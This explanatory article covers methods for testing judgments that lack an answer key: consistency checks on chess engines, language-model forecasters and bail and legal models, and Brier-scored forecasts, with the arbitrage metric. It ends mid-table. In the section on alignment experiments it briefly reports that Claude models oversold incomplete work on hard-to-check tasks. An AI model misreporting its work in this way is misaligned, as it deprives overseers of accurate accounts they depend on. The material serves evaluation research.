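# Testing judgments that have no answer key: consistency checks and forecasts that resolve later

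## What makes a judgment hard to check, and two substitutes for an answer key

An unverifiable judgment is an answer that nobody can reliably mark right or wrong when someone gives it. Suppose a training method has made this year's AI models more honest, and a company has to decide whether the method will also work on the models it plans to release next year, which do not exist yet. Once they exist, the company can test them, but it cannot safely put them where dishonesty would cause serious harm and watch what they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how researchers instead measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests or signals inside the model. They then have to judge, without an answer key, how far the proxies bear on behaviour in real use.

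An answer key holds the ground truth, the correct answers against which an examiner scores judgments. When there is no key, two methods can partly replace it. A consistency check compares answers to related questions and looks for sets of answers that cannot all be true. The other method asks a forecaster (any person, model or system that states probabilities for events) about something nobody knows yet, and scores the forecast once the answer is known. Both methods predate the current interest in AI. Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts by the middle of the twentieth century, and software engineers have long used a form of consistency check to test programs whose correct output they do not know.

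### Why some judgments resist checking

Sometimes the answer can be found, but only with a lot of time and money. A reader who wants to know whether a long research project reached the right conclusion could, in principle, repeat it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay on handing safety work over to AI systems, points out that checking some projects is not much easier than doing them, so reviewing several years' worth of work could take people many months or years. A tester who can't afford to find every answer can still pay for the answers to a sample of questions.

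Other judgments can't be checked yet because they are about future events, such as who will win an election next year. Once the election is over, anyone can look up the result.

A third difficulty arises when the question exceeds human ability. Chess programs have played better than any human for years. People can see which program won a game, but they cannot establish the ground truth for its individual moves, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) observes. In philosophy and other conceptual work, there may not even be a final result to check. Redwood Research notes that in such fields there may be no way to get a highly accurate answer by putting in more effort, so a test that relies on human graders can end up measuring how well a system imitates them.

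Finally, people may dispute the standard itself. Two judges reading the same file can disagree about bail because they weigh fairness and public safety differently. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy", as opposed to "crisp" tasks such as proving a theorem. They see a problem only in the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People reliably recognise pictures of buses, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Agreement among experts does not rule out systematic flaws. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether.

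Some of these judgments are hard to check now but easy to check later. A business plan's sales forecast for the next two quarters looks like a matter of opinion when it is presented, but six months later the accounts show how good it was. Other judgments may always be hard to check. Specialists can disagree for decades about whether a line of research rests on a sound idea. The decision under review can also prevent the outcome that would test it. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a court jails a suspect, nobody can verify the prediction that the suspect would have reoffended. The company's decision about its honesty method involves both kinds of question, since next year's test scores will arrive on schedule, but there is no set date for learning what the model would have done in a dangerous situation that nobody dared to stage.

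### Consistency checks

A programmer can find mistakes in a sine routine without a table of sines. The sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so the routine must return the same number for 20 degrees and 160 degrees. If it does not, it has a bug. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of it, extended to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge.

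Their general definition runs as follows. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ the true answers, which exist but which nobody has to know. A consistency check rests on a rule of the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

A consistency check relies on a rule that if the questions stand in relation P, the true answers must stand in relation Q. The tester finds questions that satisfy P, asks the system, and checks whether its answers satisfy Q. People must be able to verify both relations, even when they can't verify any of the answers. In the simplest rules, P means that two questions are equivalent and Q means that their answers match. Other rules concern order. For example, a world record for the 100 metres can only fall, so a forecast of the record in 2032 should not be slower than a forecast for 2028.

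Fluri and colleagues give an example with probabilities, using the 2026 football World Cup, which was then three years away. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gives it only a 40% chance of surviving, the two forecasts are inconsistent.

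We can show that the forecaster made an error without knowing anything about football. Correct probabilities would satisfy the rule, and the forecaster's two numbers do not, so at least one of them is wrong. The check does not show which one. Raising the 40% to 60% would remove the contradiction, as would cutting the 50% to 10%, and both numbers may be wrong. Still, the check finds an error that the tournament itself could have left hidden, because a single result, whether victory or an early exit, is compatible with both a 50% forecast and a 40% forecast.

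Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because answers can be consistent with each other and all be false. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never breaks the World Cup rule, since 50% is at least 50%, and also passes a test that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A rule that the chances of three rival winners cannot exceed 100% in total would catch this forecaster, but a slightly more careful one could satisfy that rule too and know just as little. Passing many checks also doesn't prove that a forecaster is consistent in general. A single counterexample is enough to disprove general consistency, but proving it requires showing that the rule holds for every possible set of questions, which is hard for most properties.

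Fluri and colleagues mostly use consistency rules that hold without exception, so that each violation is a real error, and they accept that they will miss some errors as a result. A looser rule would flag more suspicious cases, but a person would have to sort the mistakes from the false alarms. Many language models also draw their answers partly at random, so they may contradict themselves when a tester repeats a question. Averaging several answers reduces this noise, but frequent contradictions would still be a reason to distrust a model with a high-stakes decision, whatever their cause.

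Consistency checks can address all four of the difficulties above, but only by finding errors. They take few resources even when finding the answers would take many, they work before a future event has happened, and they apply to moves that no human player could evaluate. They can also help when people dispute the standards, if the parties share a rule connecting the cases. For example, judges who would set different thresholds for bail may still agree that an additional crime on a suspect's record should not make release more likely.

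### Forecasts that resolve later

A later-resolving forecast is one that a forecaster records before anyone knows the answer and that a tester scores once the question resolves. Resolution means when, and by what rule, the question gets its official answer. Writing that rule takes much of the work. "Will the honesty method work next year?" cannot resolve, because people could argue about the answer indefinitely. A version that can resolve is "Will the developer's next model give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a named test, according to results published by 31 December?", which specifies a threshold, a source and a date. It is also narrower than the question the company cares about, since the named test is again a proxy.

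The usual way to score such forecasts comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where he worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging": it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. The Brier score, in the form now common for yes-or-no questions, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

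Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ its outcome. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so published scores are not always on the same scale.

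The score has a property that many plausible alternatives lack. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and is deciding what to say. The last column of the table gives the average score the forecaster should expect, given that belief, for each probability they could state.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a real belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
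| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest statement does best, and the algebra shows that this is no accident of the numbers. With a real belief q and a stated probability p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" when stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score, and they include the Brier score among their examples. The intuitive rule of crediting forecasters with the probability they placed on what happened is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect 0.58 points for saying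 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, because an excellent forecaster could get the 0.49 in the table on an unlucky day. Over many questions, a tester can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Brier reported such a comparison for 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasts carried information, but it rained only about half the time when the forecast was 80% or higher. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

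Calibration alone is easy to achieve and of little use. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, this constant forecast scores 0.21, while the real forecasts, which varied, scored about 0.095. The Brier score thus measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, but it does not correct for the difficulty of the questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, because a forecaster in a place with steady weather can outscore a more skilful one in a place with erratic weather.

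Forecasts that resolve later allow a comparison with the truth, which consistency checks do not. They are naturally suited to questions about future events. They can also test judgments on some questions beyond human ability, as long as the result is easy to see, like the end of a chess game. When an answer is hard to check because finding it is expensive, waiting helps only if somebody eventually pays for it or events reveal it anyway. Forecasts help little when the standard itself is disputed. For example, a court's ruling will settle a forecast of how the court will rule, but not whether the court was right.

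### The gap in alignment experiments

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and its experiments need ways to test judgments that have no answer key because experimenters tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and the favourable conditions he lists, such as agreed answers and marking within seconds, are equally convenient for experimenters. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations of AI capabilities contain too few tasks with an unclear goal or a result that is hard to check. Yet AI systems may take over work such as setting research strategy and deciding whether a successor model is safe, where undetected errors could mislead a whole safety assessment. There is some evidence that AI systems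 perform worse on such work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on one researcher's use of two Claude models from before the spring of 2026, reports that the models oversold incomplete work more often when the task was difficult and a program could not easily check it. An experiment confined to easily marked tasks would tend to miss that behaviour. Redwood Research suggests forecasting as a partial substitute for tasks that can't be checked, since forecasts can be checked and may still draw on the strategic abilities those tasks require, at least in a model whose developers have not trained it directly on forecasting. Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended, so that the experimenters know the answer but the model has to exercise judgment.

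## Chess engines, GPT-4 forecasts and bail decisions: the 2023 consistency tests

Fluri and colleagues gave the first general account of how to use consistency checks on models that surpass human ability. Few such models existed outside games in 2023, so in addition to chess engines they tested language models forecasting future events and models making legal decisions. These systems were not superhuman, but their answers were also hard to mark. The forecasting models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are long out of date and their results are now of historical interest, but later researchers still build on the test designs.

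### Origins in software testing

The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), a technical report on testing programs when nobody can easily tell whether an output is right. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a person can confirm that the route exists but not that it is the shortest. The tester can instead run the program from the destination back to the start. If every link has the same length in both directions, the two distances must match. The tester can also pick a point along the route and use the program to find the shortest distances from the start to that point and from that point to the destination. These must add up to the original distance.

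Chen and colleagues generated new tests from ones a program had already passed, which testers at the time usually set aside. They gave a faulty search routine the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for the position of 25. The routine correctly returned position 6, but it could not find the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, because it skipped one number too many whenever it moved to the upper half of the remaining list.

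### Chess engines

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays far above human level. The number of search nodes measures how much it explores possible continuations before it moves. Most of the tests used 400 nodes, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela gives each position a value between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (the player will win), with 0 for a draw. The rules of chess imply that certain pairs of positions have the same value, and Fluri and colleagues built four checks on such pairs.

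The simplest check uses forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it involves no choice, so the position is worth the same before and after. For board transformations, the tester rotates or reflects a position that has no pawns and no possibility of castling. Its value should stay the same, because only pawns and castling depend on the board's direction. Position mirroring also works with pawns. White and Black exchange set-ups and the turn passes to the other colour, so the player to move faces the same task as before. In the last check, the tester plays the engine's recommended move. An evaluation is meant to assume the best play by both sides, so it should hardly change after this move. A very small change is legitimate because uncertainty about the result shrinks as the game goes on, and Fluri and colleagues did not count such changes as failures.

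Three of the checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The board transformations needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so those checks used 200,000 randomly generated positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. The table shows how often two values that should have matched differed by more than a given amount. A win and a draw differ by 1.

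| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Each board in the transformation test had seven rotated or reflected versions, and its score was the largest difference among them, so it had more chances to fail than a position compared with only one other.

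Large failures were rare, but a beginner could recognise some of them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate. The two estimates cannot both be right. A system can have such faults and still beat every human, because winning depends on the quality of its moves over whole games, and an error in one position out of several thousand seldom decides a match. But it can mislead someone who relies on the engine's evaluation of that position.

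More search reduced failures, but less than proportionally. When Fluri and colleagues raised the number of search nodes eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. For example, the share of differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%.

They also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then created the next generation by swapping pieces between pairs of the boards with the largest changes and making small random alterations. After up to 20 generations it started again with new boards, until it had examined 50,000 positions. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, the evaluation changed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of these positions (about 45), against 0.01% (about 5) in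 a random sample of the same size. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The search found more failures than random sampling only when the failures were severe. Changes above 0.05 were more common in the random sample (15.0% against about 9%), so this kind of adversarial search is useful for finding the worst cases but not for estimating how common errors are.

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed all four checks, and its results show that equally strong versions of an engine can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested one version that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older version that uses rules written by experts. They gave the older version about 50 times as many search nodes so that both played at Leela's level, and the older version was then more consistent on most measures. When they cut its search to match the newer version's, its advantage disappeared,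 and it did much worse on rotated and reflected boards. They took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

General-purpose language models do far worse on the same symmetries. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of pawnless positions that differed by a half-turn of the board. No model evaluated the two positions within three pawns of each other, a generous margin, in more than 10.6% of pairs. The models often rejected the rotated board as illegal. In 818 answers, they said one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Five of the six models ran without extended reasoning, so these rates may overstate how badly they would do with it.

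### Forecasts

The forecasting test consisted of 380 sets of related questions. Most came from an existing collection or from the researchers, and GPT-4 helped write the rest. The researchers removed questions from the collection that were due to resolve before 2025, because the models might already know about those events. They asked each question several times, separately from the related ones, and used the median answer.

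In the negation check, the probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will not must add up to 100%. The paraphrase check put each question in four wordings, which should all get the same answer. For monotonicity, the models forecast a quantity for five different years between 2025 and 2040, choosing quantities that can move only one way, such as a sprint record or the number of people who have climbed Everest. The last check used conditional questions, which ask for the probability of one event given that another occurs. Bayes' rule requires that

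P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. In one example, A was a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and B a Republican victory in the popular vote.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. For negation, a violation is strong if the probabilities given to an event happening and not happening add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

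| Check | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule, where the two models differed by five question sets out of 51. With a setting that made answers more random, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggested that more complex checks might keep exposing errors after models learned to pass the simple ones.

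However, the high rates for Bayes' rule partly reflect how it was scored. The score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 4 percentage points is enough to reach the threshold of 0.2. Suppose a model gives B a 50% chance and A a 60% chance if B happens, which makes the chance of both 30%. If it also gives A a 40% chance, it should give B a 75% chance if A happens. An answer of 85% would make the chance of both 34%, so a ten-point error in one of the four answers reaches the threshold, whereas the negation check allows a discrepancy of twenty points. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two models on Bayes' rule, but it weakens the comparison between Bayes' rule and the other checks. A successor paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), replaced these ad hoc scores with ones derived from the logical relations, including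 an arbitrage metric based on guaranteed betting profit.

Chance explains only a small part of the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the identical question four times, 6% of the sets of answers had strong violations, compared with about 31% when the wording changed. In many of its worst negation errors, the model overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question but then reported the probability of the original event. Such misreadings reveal little about how the model represents the world.

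Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to write out the opposite question and consider both before answering. GPT-4's strong negation violations dropped from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes the others. A good result on a check that a developer has specifically worked on is therefore poor evidence of consistency elsewhere.

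Current models pass many of the simple checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models and found that probabilities that should add up to 100% typically missed by two percentage points or less. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that although stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue, the probabilities that models state in separate conversations still frequently break basic rules. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found more incoherence where the logical relations between events were richer.

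### Legal decisions

One of the two legal experiments used a small language model trained to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. Its predictions matched the court's rulings about 82% of the time. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo reword a single fact in each of 500 cases, checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, and compared the predictions. When they chose the fact at random, the model was very consistent and reversed only predictions that had been close to 50%.

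They then looked inside the model to find the fact it had weighted most heavily, and reworded it. In half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, it now predicted one, while the reverse happened in only 7% of cases. Without access to the model's internal weights, a tester would have had to try many facts to discover this, and one who tried only a few might have concluded that wording made no difference.

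In the bail experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether defendants should get bail, to test whether a worse criminal record ever helped them. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. For each of 1,560 defendants, they wrote ten variants, five with a worse record and five with a better one, changing the seriousness of the charge or the number of earlier offences but not age or sex.

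In 78 cases (5%), the model's answer moved in the wrong direction for at least one variant. In most of these, the model was undecided or left the decision to the judge on either the original or a variant. Only ten were outright reversals. In three, the model denied bail to the real defendant but granted it to a variant with a worse record, and in seven it granted bail to the real defendant but denied it to a variant with a better record. With the more random setting, the total fell to 21 cases, including two outright reversals.

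Fluri and colleagues think the inconsistency rate was low because each defendant was described by only a few facts, so a model could apply a simple rule to them. A model could also pass the test with a bad rule, such as denying bail to everyone.

Earlier studies with the same data had asked whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because beyond some point an additional crime could conceivably go with a lower chance of reoffending, though this is unlikely. A model that predicted a lower chance might then be right, but granting bail because of an additional crime would be unfair whatever the statistics showed.

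### Sound but incomplete

Software testers call a method sound if everything it flags is a real error, and complete if it flags every real error. Fluri and colleagues chose strict rules to make their tests sound, but a strict rule yields sound findings only if it applies to the case at hand. A paraphrase may subtly change the question, for instance, and the researchers admit they could have missed some that did. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) describes the same difficulty in ordinary software, where a violation may come from a fault in the program or from a rule that does not hold for that input.

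Consistency checks are also harder to apply to forecasts that influence events. If a widely trusted model gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors may leave their money in and the bank will probably survive. If the model gives a 90% chance, they may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Either forecast could be accurate once people have heard it, so two different answers to the same question would not prove that one was wrong. Fluri and colleagues say that their framework, which puts questions to separate copies of a model, does not yet handle such cases.

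Researchers disagree about whether Stockfish's inconsistencies are errors. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) independently ran similar checks on more than 40,000 positions and reported deviations for every rule they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced the results but objected that the original study had searched only ten half-moves ahead. Violations were much rarer on positions from real games searched to twenty half-moves. In the program's code, they found that turning the board changes the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. That order affects which lines the engine examines, because it saves time by abandoning lines that look unpromising. At ten half-moves, this accounted for over 95% of the discrepancies on random positions. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the discrepancies always disappeared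 once the search was deep enough. Martin and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was "a feature, not a bug".

The programmers probably have nothing to repair, since forcing a fixed order would slow the engine down without making it play better. The individual evaluations are still wrong. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish, searching twenty half-moves deep, put one side ahead by 0.66 pawns, and by 2.17 pawns once the colours were exchanged. The first is a slight advantage and the second a decisive one, so at least one of them misleads a player who stops the analysis there. A violation is therefore sound evidence of error at a given amount of search, but weaker evidence about what the same system would answer with more.

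The checks are sound, but they miss many errors. An engine that overvalued knights would misjudge a board and its mirror image by the same amount, so it would pass the mirroring check every time. Leela's evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01% of cases, but Leela could misjudge positions by that much more often, because the check counts only errors that differ between the two versions of a board. Failure rates also depend on which inputs the tester tries, as the genetic algorithm and the reworded human-rights cases both showed.

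The problem grows as models improve, because random testing may then find no inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues expect testers to need guided searches, or looser rules with people or trusted models sorting through the results afterwards. They leave open whether any search can find the important inconsistencies in a reasonable time.

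## Scoring forecasters by guaranteed betting profit

The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. A forecaster who gives them 50% and 60% is off by ten points, as is one who gives them 89% and 1%. Fluri and colleagues' 2023 scores treated these errors as equal, although the second forecaster's two answers imply odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1 on the same event. Their scores for different checks also had no common unit, so adding them up did not give a meaningful total.

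Daniel Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* in December 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They replaced these scores with the amount a bettor could be certain of winning from the forecaster. They also measured the forecasters' accuracy to find out whether consistency predicts it.

### The ten checks

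All ten checks concern yes-or-no questions. In the table, F(P) is the probability a forecaster states for event P, and F(Q∣P) is the probability stated for Q if P occurs. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The last column shows the result for a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

| Check | Condition | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 | passes |
| PARAPHRASE | F(P) = F(Q), where Q is P reworded | passes |
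| CONSEQUENCE | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q | passes |
| AND | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P∧Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | passes |
| OR | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P∨Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | passes |
| ANDOR | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P∨Q) + F(P∧Q) | passes |
| BUT | F(P∨Q) = F(P) + F(¬P∧Q) | fails |
| COND | F(P) × F(Q∣P) = F(P∧Q) | fails |
| CONDCOND | F(P) × F(Q∣P) × F(R∣P∧Q) = F(P∧Q∧R) | fails |
| EXPEVIDENCE | F(P) = F(P∣Q) × F(Q) + F(P∣¬Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | passes |

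NEGATION and PARAPHRASE carry over from the 2023 tests. COND concerns two events in sequence. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance to an interest-rate cut in March, and a 50% chance to another in June if the March cut happens, the chance of both cuts must be 20%.

EXPEVIDENCE requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the same person would make after learning the answer to a second question, weighted by the probability of each answer. In one of the paper's examples, the first question is whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the second is whether the Democrats will win the House in the 2026 midterms. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance, and gives the revenue target a 10% chance if they win and 5% if they lose. The forecast for the revenue target must then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

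A forecaster that always answers 50% fails COND. If P has a 50% chance, and Q has a 50% chance once P has happened, the chance of both is 25%, but this forecaster says 50%. It passes NEGATION and PARAPHRASE, and it passes EXPEVIDENCE because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 report from the forecasting-agent company FutureSearch, correctly calls such an agent useless but wrongly calls it "perfectly consistent".

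Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would find it hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But a forecaster with a consistent picture could still know nothing about the events. One who treated every basic event as an independent coin toss, and calculated a 25% chance that any two would both happen, would pass all ten checks.

### A bettor who cannot lose

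Suppose a bookmaker uses the inconsistent forecasts of 50% and 60% as prices. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it does not happen costs 60 cents. A bettor sells the bookmaker one of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps ten cents whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at a forecaster's own odds that loses the forecaster money in every possible case. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when the forecaster's probabilities are not coherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all.

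Checking only whether a Dutch book exists is too crude a test. If prices stayed fixed, the bettor could repeat the trade forever, and so make as much money from a contradiction of 0.1 percentage points as from one of 50. Every real forecaster would fail this test, because even a good election model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

Paleka and colleagues solved this by replacing the bookmaker with a logarithmic market maker, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, which changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ gains ln(p₁/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not. One of these amounts is always negative, so moving a single price risks a loss. But when several prices contradict each other, the trader can move them together so that the gains outweigh the losses in every case, and no guaranteed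 profit remains once the prices are consistent.

The arbitrage metric, V, is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For questions x₁, …, xₙ it is

V = max over new prices p₁, …, pₙ of [ min over possible outcomes of (g₁ + … + gₙ) ],

where gᵢ is the trader's gain on question i: ln(pᵢ/F(xᵢ)) if the answer is yes, and ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − F(xᵢ))) if it is no. A bet on a conditional question is void, with a gain of 0, if the condition does not occur. The minimum covers only outcomes that are logically possible. For NEGATION there are two, since either P or its opposite must happen.

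For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the trader moves the price of P to p and the price of its opposite to 1 − p. If P happens, the total gain is ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4), and if it does not, the gain is ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6). Raising p increases the first total and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal, at p ≈ 0.45. Both totals are then about 0.0102, or one cent. The same reasoning gives a general formula for NEGATION:

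V = −2 ln( √(F(P) × (1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(¬P)) ).

Forecasts of 50% and 51% yield a profit of only about 0.0001. The error is a tenth as large as with 50% and 60%, but the profit is about a hundredth as large, so small random differences between runs barely affect the score. Errors near certainty yield a much larger profit. For forecasts of 89% and 1%, V is about 0.057, more than five times its value for 50% and 60%. The always-50% forecaster scores about 0.069 on COND.

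A set of forecasts fails a check if V is at least 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose this threshold because it corresponds to giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. The 2023 threshold for a strong violation was looser, at a combined 120%, or about 0.04 on the new scale, so the two papers' failure rates are not comparable. Andrews and Sarkar later based their own tests of language models on guaranteed profit. They stress that this profit measures incoherence and is not a financial return, since nobody can trade on the forecasts.

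The frequentist metric, the paper's alternative, starts from a forecaster who honestly estimates each probability by simulating the world n times and counting how often the event happens. Chance alone would make such estimates slightly inconsistent. The metric measures how many standard deviations a set of forecasts lies from consistency, rescaled so that n drops out. For NEGATION it is the distance of F(P) + F(¬P) from 1, divided by

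√( F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(¬P)(1 − F(¬P)) ),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The threshold, 0.129, corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level. A pair of forecasts of 50% and 59% scores 0.128 and just passes.

### From news and prediction markets to question sets

To compare consistency with accuracy, the researchers needed questions with known answers that the models could not have learned in training. They took more than 500 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms, and kept the 242 that passed a quality check. They also used 1,000 questions that language models had written from news articles, a method that has its own biases. Another model with web access verified the answers to the news questions, with an error rate below 5% in the team's tests. All the events happened after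 the models' training data ended, so the accuracy test was a backtest, in which models forecast past events as though they were still in the future.

GPT-4o then turned the questions into logically related sets. For NEGATION, it only had to write the opposite of each question, including the detailed rules for resolving it. Checks with two or more events needed events that made sense together. For example, few people would want to know whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion if Sri Lanka's rice production rises by 40%. A language model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated ones for each check.

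Another model call checked whether the logical relation held. The instructions for CONSEQUENCE included a deceptive example, which asked whether Asia will have at least 3 billion people in 2050 if at least half of the world's population lives there. It probably will, but this follows only if the world population is at least 6 billion, which the question does not say, so the verifier had to reject the pair. If the verifier accepted an invalid pair, even sensible answers would count as inconsistent.

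The forecasters were language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most took part in two versions, one that answered directly and one that first reasoned step by step. They could not search for news. They received each question separately, so they could not adjust an answer to match a related one. Each forecaster answered 500 question sets per check, 5,000 in total, except o1-preview, which answered 50 per check because of its cost.

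o1-mini failed between 18% and 66% of the sets by the arbitrage metric, depending on the check and the collection. It failed more than half of the NEGATION sets. Its guaranteed loss on the news questions, averaged over the ten checks, was about twice that of GPT-4o-mini answering directly, so step-by-step reasoning did not ensure consistency across separate questions. These rates are now out of date, as most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on two simple consistency measures, one for outcomes that imply each other and one for outcomes that exclude each other.

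### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

For each check, Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' average violation with their average Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, platform questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, platform questions | Frequentist, news questions |
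|---|---|---|---|---|
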